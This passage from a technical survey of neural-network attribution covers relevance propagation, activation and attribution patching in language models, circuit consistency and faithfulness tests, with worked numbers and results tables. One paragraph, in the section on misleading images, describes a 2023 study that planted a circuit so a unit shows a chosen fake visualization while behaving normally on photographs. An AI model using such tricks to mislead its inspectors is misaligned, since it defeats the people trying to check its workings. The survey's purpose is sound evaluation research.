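Concept relevance propagation shows which parts of a particular image contribute to the output through a given filter. It runs LRP from the output back to the filter's layer, sets the relevance of every other filter in that layer to zero and continues to the pixels. In the small network with the basic LRP rule, h1 has a relevance of 10, so restricting the pass to h1 gives x1 a score of 6 and x2 a score of 4. Ordinary LRP also passes −6 to x1 and −4 to x2 through h2, so both inputs score 0 and the bias of h2 gets the whole output of 4.

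Melander and colleagues make similar maps for their modes by following the gradient through only the chosen channels. Two modes in the seventh layer of ResNet-50 matched the class "violin". The maps for these modes highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands, including in images of other classes.

*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to filters in several layers at once. It assigns relevance to walks, each of which passes through one neuron per layer from the input to the output. LRP divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs, and a walk's relevance is the product of these shares along the walk. The relevances of all walks add up to 1. The joint relevance of two filters is the total relevance of the walks that pass through both.

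Suppose filters c and d in a late layer receive 0.6 and 0.4 of the relevance. Filter c passes 90 percent of its share to filter a in an earlier layer and 10 percent to filter b. Filter d passes 25 percent to a and 75 percent to b.

| | Through c | Through d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| b | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Filter a ranks well ahead of b when filters are ranked individually, but the joint relevances show that b is the main source of what d uses. If d is the filter that distinguishes a beagle from a foxhound, b may be more interesting than a. Ordinary LRP is the joint relevance of a pixel and an output, and concept relevance propagation adds a filter to that pair.

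To check joint relevance, Xiong and colleagues compare it with a removal test. For sets of filters S1 and S2 in different layers, they compute

f(x) − f(without S1) − f(without S2) + f(without both).

If S1 affects the output only through S2, and S2 gets all its input from S1, removing either has the same effect as removing both, and the test result equals that effect. If their effects add up, the result is zero. Xiong and colleagues report that joint relevance agrees with such tests better than existing methods do, and that in VGG16 it finds combinations of channels that scores for single layers can miss. Joint relevance still depends on the choice of LRP rule, because the rule determines the share of relevance passed on at each step of the walk.

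### Filters with several meanings and misleading images

All these ways of describing a filter work best when the filter detects one thing, but many filters respond to several unrelated things. In 2020 Olah and colleagues described a filter in the classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. One explanation is that a network has more patterns to represent than filters, so it reuses filters for patterns that rarely occur together.

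A filter that responds to both cats and cars can correctly rank high for both "tabby cat" and "sports car". But if cats activate it slightly more than cars do, its ten strongest images may all show cats, and someone might label it a cat filter and conclude that the network uses cat features to recognize cars. Looking at the strongest images within each class where the filter ranks high reduces this risk, as does sampling images from the whole range of activations. Looking at groups of filters can also help, because a shared filter can belong to one mode with other cat filters and to another with other car filters.

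Another weakness of feature visualizations is that the artificial images are unlike anything in the training data. In 2023 Geirhos and colleagues showed how to exploit this to hide what a unit does. They added a small circuit to the network that distinguishes photographs from the images produced during feature visualization. The unit behaved as before on photographs, but its visualization showed an unrelated picture they had chosen. They also found that many layers of unmanipulated networks process feature visualizations differently from photographs. A visualization therefore provides only guesses about what a filter responds to, and researchers have to test each guess on real photographs with and without the suspected pattern.

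## Scoring the components of language models

A transformer language model has no convolutional filters. Each layer adds to the numbers that represent each token, and the running total is called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes this stream as a shared communication channel. Each component reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so it can affect every later layer, not only the next one.

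Researchers can score a language model's attention heads, neurons or learned features. Each attention step consists of several heads, each with its own attention weights. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) that follows is a small network that processes each token separately. Its hidden units are the neurons, which resemble filters because they apply the same weights at every token. Like filters, neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also score the features that sparse autoencoders learn from a layer's activations. The five models that Li and Subramani tested have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

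### Activation patching

Setting a component of a language model to zero is an imprecise test of what the component does. To complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the model has to represent that the sentence is in English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a component could disturb any of these. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend replacing the component's activation with its value on a similar prompt instead. Using a prompt that names the Louvre finds components that deal with the landmark, while using an Italian translation finds components that deal with the language.

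The procedure needs a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt and a target. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the target.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved in step 1.
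4. Repeat step 3 for every component.

The target here is the logit difference LD, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Dividing by the gap between the first two runs puts all the effects on one scale:

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

If LD is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after the patch, the recovery is 6/8 = 0.75. A component with no effect scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean answer scores 1. A negative score means the patch pushed the model further towards "Rome".

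The scores depend on how one corrupts the prompt. Some researchers add random noise to the representation of the subject instead of naming another landmark. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, patching five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the scores peaked clearly around layer 16, but this peak almost disappeared when they swapped landmarks. They also used sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. One attention head in GPT-2 Small helps by detecting the repeated name, but with noise it scored as harmful. Noise probably disrupts that head's normal behaviour, so swapping in a similar word is safer.

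### What a single patch can miss

Step 3 restores one component in a corrupted run. One can also do the reverse and corrupt one component in a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the two tests can give different answers when components work together:

| How components A and B combine | Restoring one of them in a corrupted run | Corrupting one of them in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | No effect | Breaks the behaviour |
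| Either is enough | Restores the behaviour | No effect |

*PatchLens* (2026) treats an unchanged output in the first test as a sign that the relevant information is elsewhere in the model. As the table shows, this inference can fail when both components are necessary, because each can hold half of the information and still score zero. Running the test in both directions avoids this mistake.

Some components in real models compensate when others are switched off. In the task with two names, some attention heads copy the right name to the output. When researchers switch these heads off, backup heads that normally do little take over some of the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70 percent of a lost effect, so a component that adds 10 to the logit would seem to add only 3.

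*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates that, under one set of assumptions, patching components one at a time misses 30 percent of the dimensions of a class of cubic functions with two components, and 71.4 percent with five. Both figures match a count of polynomial terms. For example, a cubic polynomial in two activations has ten terms, three of which contain both activations. Changing one activation while the other stays at zero never reveals those three.

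### Attribution patching

Activation patching takes one run per component for each pair of prompts, so 1,188 components and 1,000 pairs take about 1.2 million runs. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components at once for each pair.

Let a be a component's activation in the corrupted run, δ the change that would bring it to its clean value, and M the target as a function of that activation. The exact effect of the patch is M(a + δ) − M(a). Replacing M with its tangent at a gives

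estimated effect = δ · ∇M(a),

which is the activation difference times the gradient. For a component with many values, such as an attention head, one multiplies each difference by its own gradient and adds up the products. The clean and corrupted runs provide the differences, and one backward pass provides the gradients for every component.

The estimate leaves out the curvature of M. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, expand the effect one step further:

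exact effect = δ · ∇M(a) + ½ · δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M at a. Suppose that M(a) = a³, a = 1 and δ = 1. The exact effect is 8 − 1 = 7. The gradient is 3, so attribution patching gives 3. The second derivative is 6, so the next term adds 3 and the estimate becomes 6. Splitting the change into two steps and applying the same formula to each gives 6.75. The remaining error falls from 1 to 0.25, and doubling the number of steps generally divides it by about four.

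### Averaged gradients and relevance patching

Integrated gradients can also account for curvature. There are two ways to apply it here, and they measure different effects. The first moves a single component from a to a + δ and leaves the rest of the model in the corrupted run. With enough points, the result equals the exact effect of the patch (in the example, the average slope of a³ between 1 and 2 is 7). But this takes a separate series of gradients for each component, while an exact patch gives the same number in one run.

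The second version, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), moves the whole input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. At each of m points along the way, a backward pass gives the gradients for all components. A component's score is its total change in activation times its average gradient, which is the internal influence from the section on filters. Because all the components change together, EAP-IG doesn't converge to the effect of patching one of them alone. Like conductance, it can give credit to redundant components that patching one component at a time would miss.

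Relevance patching keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses the LRP rules for transformers and holds the attention weights fixed, as in CP-LRP. On 100 pairs of prompts for the task with two names, the correlation with exact patching for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. A correlation doesn't show that the estimated effects are the right size, but here it suggests that relevance patching ranks the MLP outputs usefully and attribution patching doesn't. The gain was smaller for attention outputs, possibly because holding the attention weights fixed leaves out effects on where later heads attend.

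The table compares the computation for one pair of prompts.

| Method | Computation |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 2 forward runs, plus 1 per component |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward runs and 1 backward pass |
| Relevance patching | 2 forward runs and 1 backward pass |
| EAP-IG with m points | About m forward runs and m backward passes |
| Integrated gradients for one component at a time, S points | S forward runs and S backward passes per component |
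| Second-order correction in K steps | K forward runs and 2K backward passes per component |

### How far off the estimates are

Zhang and Wang measured the errors on models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each prompt, they took the five components with the largest exact effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The table shows some of the results for the two-name task and factual recall.

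| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, 1 step | Second-order, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

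The correction works well when the patch is a modest change. In Pythia-410M, the change was so large that a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. For facts, the error stayed above 40 percent even with integrated gradients computed at ten points. This method should approach the exact effect as the number of points increases, so either ten points were far too few or the remaining error has another source.

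The study also found that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the change. The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of the whole network's response. Zhang and Wang therefore propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. In GPT-2 Small, one head ranked 7th by exact effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its reliability score was 1.32, far above their warning threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

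The correction is less convincing as a way of saving computation. It takes a forward run and two backward passes per component, while an exact patch takes one forward run and has no error. Computing the reliability score already requires the second-order term, so using the score to decide which components to correct saves little. It seems simpler to patch the doubtful components exactly.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, take roughly this approach. They noticed that on a single prompt, the estimates for many components have errors of the same sign. They patch a small representative sample of components exactly, take the median error and add it to the estimates for the unmeasured components. If the sampled estimates are typically 0.02 too low, for example, every remaining estimate rises by 0.02. They use their remaining exact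 patches on the components with the largest estimates.

In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, making 256 exact measurements per layer gave an average error 17 to 26 percent lower than spending the same time only on checking the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. Using the errors of the largest components to correct the others increased the error in eight of nine settings.

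A component's error also tends to recur from prompt to prompt, so a correction learned on a few prompts can be applied to the rest. This correction cut the error in effects averaged over many factual prompts by 75 to 79 percent in two models. But on the task with two names, it raised the error by 52 percent in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the choice of measurements, which over-represented components with large estimates and so biased the estimate of the average error.

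The reliability of attribution patching can also differ greatly between models that do the same job. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instruction, such as by changing "left" to "right", then patched layers in the part of each model that generates movements and measured the effect on the error of the predicted movement. Attribution patching had a correlation of 0.946 with exact patching in GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 in π0.5, which was not statistically significant.

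Instructions with reversed directions caused the worst errors in π0.5. In several layers, attribution patching estimated an effect near zero or slightly positive, while the exact effect was clearly negative. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the change in direction may cross a threshold or saturate something in later layers, which a linear approximation can't capture. But leaving out these instructions raised the correlation only to 0.097. The two models differ in many ways, so the study doesn't establish which design difference matters. Because a good match in one model doesn't guarantee a good match in another, the comparison is worth repeating for each model, and a few dozen exact patches are enough to detect a failure this large.

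### Direct contribution and total effect

Even exact scores can rank components very differently if they measure different things. One example comes from reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) uses the fact that the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final residual stream. Each component adds to that stream, so the reward splits exactly into one direct contribution per component, apart from a constant and the adjustment for normalization.

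Nadaf compared these contributions with activation patching for 64 attention and MLP blocks in each of two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. The patch replaced a block's activation on the preferred response with its activation on the rejected one. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM. On a pair of responses that differed in helpfulness, the last three MLPs of Skywork had the largest direct contributions (5.6, 1.9 and 0.9), but the first two MLPs had the largest patching effects (30.3 and 11.5).

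A component's direct contribution is what it adds to the final sum. Its total effect also includes the changes it causes in later components. Suppose that the reward is A + B, where A = 1 and a later component computes B = 5·A. The direct contributions are 1 and 5, so B seems more important. But removing A lowers the reward from 6 to 0, while removing B lowers it only to 1, so A has the larger total effect. Early layers often resemble A because later layers build on their output. Path patching can separate the two effects by passing a change along only one connection, such as the one from A straight to the output.

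Nadaf attributes the small patching effects of late MLPs to redundancy, since other routes can compensate. That can't be the whole explanation for the last MLP, because nothing after it could compensate. Another possible reason is that a patch only measures the difference between two responses. If a block adds 5.6 to the reward of both, swapping its activations doesn't change the difference. The correlations also use only one pair of responses per quality, with three qualities per model, so their exact values mean little, but the distinction between direct and total effects doesn't depend on them.

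### Scores for autoencoder features

People may be inclined to interpret an autoencoder feature's score because the feature can have a readable meaning, such as praise in a film review. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether such scores predict the effect of changing the feature. They used GPT-2 Small and an autoencoder with 32,768 features for its seventh layer. They trained separate small classifiers to predict a review's sentiment from the features and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the prediction. They then increased 116 features one at a time inside GPT-2, a technique called steering, and measured how much each increase changed the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

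The correlation between the size of the SHAP score and the size of the steering effect was only 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. The signed scores did not predict the direction of the effect. In the neural network, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated much better with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them predicts the effect of an intervention.

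Part of the mismatch arises because the SHAP scores explain the added classifier, while steering tests GPT-2's own later layers. A feature can help the classifier predict sentiment even if GPT-2 barely uses it to choose the next word. The experiment shows that scores from such a classifier can't replace a test on the language model, but it provides weaker evidence about scores computed directly on the language model's logits.

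### Do the same components recur?

Researchers often collect the highest-scoring components for a task into a circuit, a small part of the network that is supposed to produce the behaviour. Li and Subramani asked whether such a circuit stays the same across examples and whether it is specific to its task. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used EAP-IG or relevance patching to select the top 10 percent of components. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples.

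They measured consistency as the share of an example's selected components that belonged to the task's circuit. They measured specificity by comparing the loss of accuracy on a task when they switched off its own circuit with the average loss when they switched off the circuits of the other five tasks.

| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
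|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra loss from the task's own circuit (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Whole heads and MLP blocks recurred reliably, but switching off another task's circuit did almost as much damage as switching off the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but they included only a tiny fraction of the neurons that scored highly on any one example. Autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons, so using more interpretable units did not solve the problem.

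The choice of scoring method changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. For heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23 percent of their combined components. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56 percent. A description of "the circuit" for a task therefore needs to state which method was used and which kind of component it scored.

Neurons can also be only partly specific to a language. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) looks for neurons in LLaMA2-7B that support a particular language, using AttnLRP to select those whose relevance is unusually concentrated in a few inputs of that language. Switching off the Vietnamese set lowered accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 37 to 22 percent, but it also lowered English accuracy from 46 to 35 percent. Switching off a set chosen by activation had no harmful effect. The method did not work for Chinese,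 where switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy from 34.7 to 33.1 percent, a smaller drop than the one to 31.7 percent from switching off random neurons.

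## Testing whether the scores describe the network

Nobody knows the correct scores for an ordinary trained network, so most tests of faithfulness check something that should follow if the scores are right. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least computation, because a failure there often points to a bug or an unsuitable method, and finding it early saves the work of running the rest.

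### Do the scores add up?

The first test, the completeness check, applies to methods designed to satisfy completeness. Their scores should add up to the change in the target from the baseline to the input. If they don't, integrated gradients may need more steps, or there may be a mismatch. For example, the scores may be for the probability while the change is measured in the logit, or preprocessing may have changed the baseline's colour.

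Sarpong and Commey point out that the completeness check is trivial for methods that satisfy completeness by design. A pass shows only that the arithmetic is right, because errors in individual scores can cancel. Plain gradients, Grad-CAM and RISE aren't designed to satisfy completeness, so failing the check doesn't count against them.

Infidelity, a measure that Yeh and colleagues introduced, extends the comparison to partial changes. For a set of removals, it is

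infidelity = average of (total score of the removed features − actual drop in the target)².

The table applies it to two sets of scores for the small network: the integrated-gradients scores and the pair with the lowest possible infidelity over these three removals.

| Removed | Actual drop | Drop predicted by (2.4, 1.6) | Drop predicted by (1.33, 1.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.33 |
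| x2 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.33 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 2.67 |
| Infidelity | | 2.77 | 1.78 |

The pair with the lowest infidelity violates completeness. No pair can reach zero infidelity, because additive scores can't represent two inputs that can substitute for each other. The result also depends on which inputs the test removes. If it always removed both inputs together, integrated gradients would have zero infidelity.

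### Randomizing the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, so an image can look like an explanation even if it has nothing to do with the network. To detect this problem, the paper proposed replacing the trained weights with random ones, scoring the same image again and comparing the two maps. If the maps are nearly identical, the scores can't depend much on what the network has learned.

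"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the layers of the image classifier Inception v3 and two smaller networks one after another, starting at the output. The scores from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed clearly. The scores from guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, did not change no matter how many layers were randomized.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, a bird was still visible in the maps after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized, and the pixels' ranking by absolute score stayed similar. But the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply a slope by the pixel's value, so the object's shape remains visible whatever the slopes are. The comparison should therefore use signed scores when the sign is meaningful.

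In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them. Gradient maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, even though the digit's shape was no longer related to its label.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute how much a failure proves, arguing that the choice of images can cause it. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may reasonably do the same. In one of the tasks they built to avoid this problem, each image contained two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted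 the correct photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. The evidence consists of example maps, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights. A failure is still a good reason not to use the method on that network and kind of image.

A better result on this test doesn't mean a better method either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that random noise gets close to the best possible result, because the usual measure of image similarity depends on how strongly two maps vary together, and independent noise doesn't vary with any other map. Gradient maps are noisy, which may explain part of their success on the test.

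Binder and colleagues also give three reasons why a faithful map should stay partly the same:

- **Ignored features:** If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake matter.
- **Skip connections:** When they randomized one convolutional layer in a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their old values, because much of the signal bypassed that layer.
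- **Strong activations:** Large activations tend to produce large contributions even through random weights. Suppose one group of activations is five times as large as another group of the same size. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it only about 6 percent of the time.

The rankings from the randomization test also conflicted with those from a removal test. Binder and colleagues tested three networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although they had done worse than those methods under randomization. The researchers conclude that randomization should be used only as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the scores. *Hidden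 Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as one of several diagnostics, randomizing the weights in the last three fully connected layers of VGG16.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve tests whether the highest-scoring regions affect the output most. Remove the regions one at a time, highest score first, and record the target after each step. Then do the same in random order. Suppose an image has four regions and a logit of 8:

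| Order | None removed | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | All removed | Area | Area divided by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By score | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.375 |
| Random | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4.75 | 0.59 |

If each step is a quarter of the image and straight lines join the points, the area under the curve for the scored order is (8/2 + 5 + 2 + 1 + 0/2) / 4 = 3.0. Dividing by the original logit makes images with different logits comparable. A smaller area is better, and the scored order's area is about 0.22 smaller than the random order's.

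An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the regions in the same order, so a larger area is better.

A single random order can do well by chance, so it is better to average over many orders and inputs. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) calculates the gap between the scored and random curves for each of 30 sales series and tests whether the average gap differs from zero. The scored order was significantly better for both deletion and insertion with every random seed. This shows that the order was informative on average, but not that it was right for any particular series.

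Beating a random order is also a low standard. The main object in a photograph usually has sharp edges and is often near the centre, so an order based on edges or on distance from the centre would probably beat a random one without using the network. Including such an order as a second control shows whether the method does any better.

The curves test only the order of the scores. Scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 produce the same curves as scores of 100, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity depends on the sizes of the scores, so the two tests complement each other.

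A scored curve no better than the random one counts as a failure unless the inputs are redundant. The small network's two inputs are redundant, so removing them in either order gives an area of 3, and no method could beat a random order. Redundancy is also one possible cause when a curve stays flat until most of the image is gone.

### Retraining after removal

A steep deletion curve may partly reflect the network's reaction to masked images, which are unlike its training data. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to avoid this problem:

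1. Score every image in the training and test sets.
2. Remove a fixed share of each image, highest scores first.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after random removal.

The new network was trained on masked images, so they are familiar to it. If its accuracy is still low, the removed pixels must have contained information that it can't recover from the remaining pixels. On this test, many popular methods did no better than removing pixels at random.

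*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., November 2025) attributes much of this poor performance to a flaw in the test. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so features with negative scores stay in the image, where they can reveal the label.

For example, suppose an upright stroke appears in 30 images of class A and 70 images of class B. The stroke is better evidence for B, so it gets a positive score in the B images and a negative one in the A images. ROAR removes it from the B images and leaves it in the A images. This raises the chance that an image with the stroke belongs to A from 30 percent to 100 percent, so the new network can use the stroke to recognize A perfectly. Cai and colleagues prove that removal makes such features more informative under mild conditions.

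ROAR also assumes that the original network used all the information in the data. If two cues identify a class and the original network uses only one, removing the inputs with the highest scores will leave the other cue in place even when the scores are correct, and the new network can learn to use it. As with pruning and retraining, the result then reflects what a new network can learn rather than what the original network used.

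The proposed fix is to keep the highest-scoring features, remove the rest and retrain. Good scores should now lead to high accuracy. The table shows the accuracy in percent after removing 90 percent of each image. STL-10, like CIFAR-10, is a set of small photographs.

| Dataset and test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, highest scores removed (lower is better) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
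| CIFAR-10, highest scores removed | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| STL-10, highest scores removed | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| Handwritten digits, highest scores kept (higher is better) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, highest scores kept | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL-10, highest scores kept | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

Under ROAR, every method did worse than random removal on every dataset. When the highest-scoring input features were kept instead, every method did at least as well as random, and integrated gradients had the highest average each time. Its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 was smaller than the variation between training runs.

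Full retraining takes too much computation for large networks, so Cai and colleagues also tried retraining only the last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this takes about a hundredth of the computation. It also keeps most of the original network, so the result depends more on the network that produced the scores. They paired this test with a removal test that avoids the sign problem by first removing the parts of the image with the largest absolute scores. The next table shows ImageNet accuracy after removing 40 percent of each image, for the convolutional network ResNet50 and the vision transformer Swin-T.

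| Method | ResNet50, highest kept (higher is better) | ResNet50, largest removed (lower is better) | Swin-T, highest kept (higher is better) | Swin-T, largest removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.3 | 43.3 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Gradient | 36.4 | 32.7 | 49.7 | 54.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.0 | 22.6 | 43.8 | 29.8 |
| Gradient times input | 46.2 | 29.2 | 55.9 | 53.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 51.9 | 25.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
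| Expected gradients | 51.1 | 25.2 | 67.8 | 50.4 |
| Integrated gradients with noise along the path | 57.6 | 22.3 | 69.3 | 38.5 |

Integrated gradients did well on ResNet50 but poorly on Swin-T, where removing the pixels with the largest scores did less damage than removing pixels at random. Cai and colleagues suggest that much of the straight-line path may lie in a saturated region, or that the effects of interacting features may cancel along it. Adding noise to the points on the path largely solved the problem.

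SmoothGrad had the worst result when its highest scores were kept, but the best or nearly the best when its largest scores were removed. This is probably because the first test uses the sign of the scores and the second ignores it. A gradient's sign shows whether brightening a pixel would raise the logit, not whether the pixel supports the class. SmoothGrad therefore seems to find the important places without showing the direction of their effect.

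The explanation of the sign problem is convincing because it has a proof and a clear mechanism. The evidence that the repaired tests rank methods correctly is weaker. Cai and colleagues support the tests partly by noting that integrated gradients performs best, as theory predicts, so the same results can't also be independent evidence for integrated gradients. They also fill removed pixels with the baseline that integrated gradients uses, which may favour that method. If the scores are for the correct label, the outline of the kept pixels could itself reveal that label to the retrained network.

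### Stability under small changes

The next test is to change something that should hardly matter and see how much the scores change. For example, one can add slight noise to the input, confirm that the output stays nearly the same, and compare the scores from before and after. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the scores when the input changes by no more than a chosen distance.

In the small network, moving the input from (1, 0.99) to (1.01, 1) raises the output only from 3.98 to 4. The gradient for each input drops from 2 to 0 because x1 + x2 crosses the threshold where the output stops increasing. The integrated-gradients scores hardly change, going from (2, 1.98) to (2.01, 1.99).

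Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, combine several kinds of change in one framework. They measure the drift, which is the average distance between the original scores and the scores after a small change, and convert it into

reliability = 1 / (1 + drift).

A drift of 0.25 gives a reliability of 0.8. The changes tested include input noise, redundant features, later checkpoints of the same training run and retraining with another random seed. SHAP and integrated gradients reportedly showed widespread instability on brain recordings, motion sensors, electricity demand and small photographs.

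A high reliability doesn't show that the scores are correct, since a method that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect 1. In experiments by Sengupta and colleagues, some of the most reliable measures were statistics of how strongly a feature and the output vary together over the whole dataset. The researchers describe two of these as reference points that don't explain individual predictions. Reliability can also depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises an ordinary distance from 0.25 to 2.5 and lowers the reliability from 0.8 to 0.29, so one should put the scores on a common scale first.

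Retraining with a new seed produces a different network, so even accurate scores can change. Suppose that x1 and x2 are always equal in the training data. One run may learn y = x1 and another y = x2, with identical predictions on all the data. Good scores should then differ completely between the two networks. If scores vary across seeds, that is a reason not to draw conclusions about the task from one network, but it doesn't prove that the method describes any of the networks incorrectly. Scoring the same network twice does test the method, which is especially important for LIME and other methods that rely on random samples.

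### Networks and data with known answers

A test with known answers needs a network whose workings the researchers already understand. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand so that each network shows one kind of behaviour. In the "conflict" network, one feature cancels another. In the "interaction" network, a feature's weight depends on a second feature. The "meaningful zero" network responds to a value of zero, such as a heart rate of zero. The last network in the table computes a logical AND. The numbers are mean squared errors, so 0 is perfect.

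| Method | Conflict | Interaction | Meaningful zero | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.094 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley values from random orders | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.355 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

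No method was best on every network. The gradient-based methods did poorly when features cancelled each other out, because the cancellation pushed the hidden units' gradients to zero. Gradient times input failed when a feature's value of zero was meaningful, because it multiplies each gradient by the feature's value and so gives that feature a score of zero.

Lee and colleagues attribute Kernel SHAP's errors to its use of a linear model for a nonlinear network. But with Kernel SHAP's weights, a linear fit that includes every subset recovers the exact Shapley values, however nonlinear the network is. The method based on random orders estimates the same values with much smaller errors, so Kernel SHAP's errors more likely come from using too few samples.

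The benchmark also revealed an error in the Captum library's version of DeepLIFT. One network has features that raise every class's logit equally and so don't affect the probabilities. Captum gave these features large scores, with an error of 62.9. The original DeepLIFT paper recommends a normalization step for scores computed on logits, but Captum applied it only to scores computed on probabilities. Using logits with the normalization reduced the error to zero.

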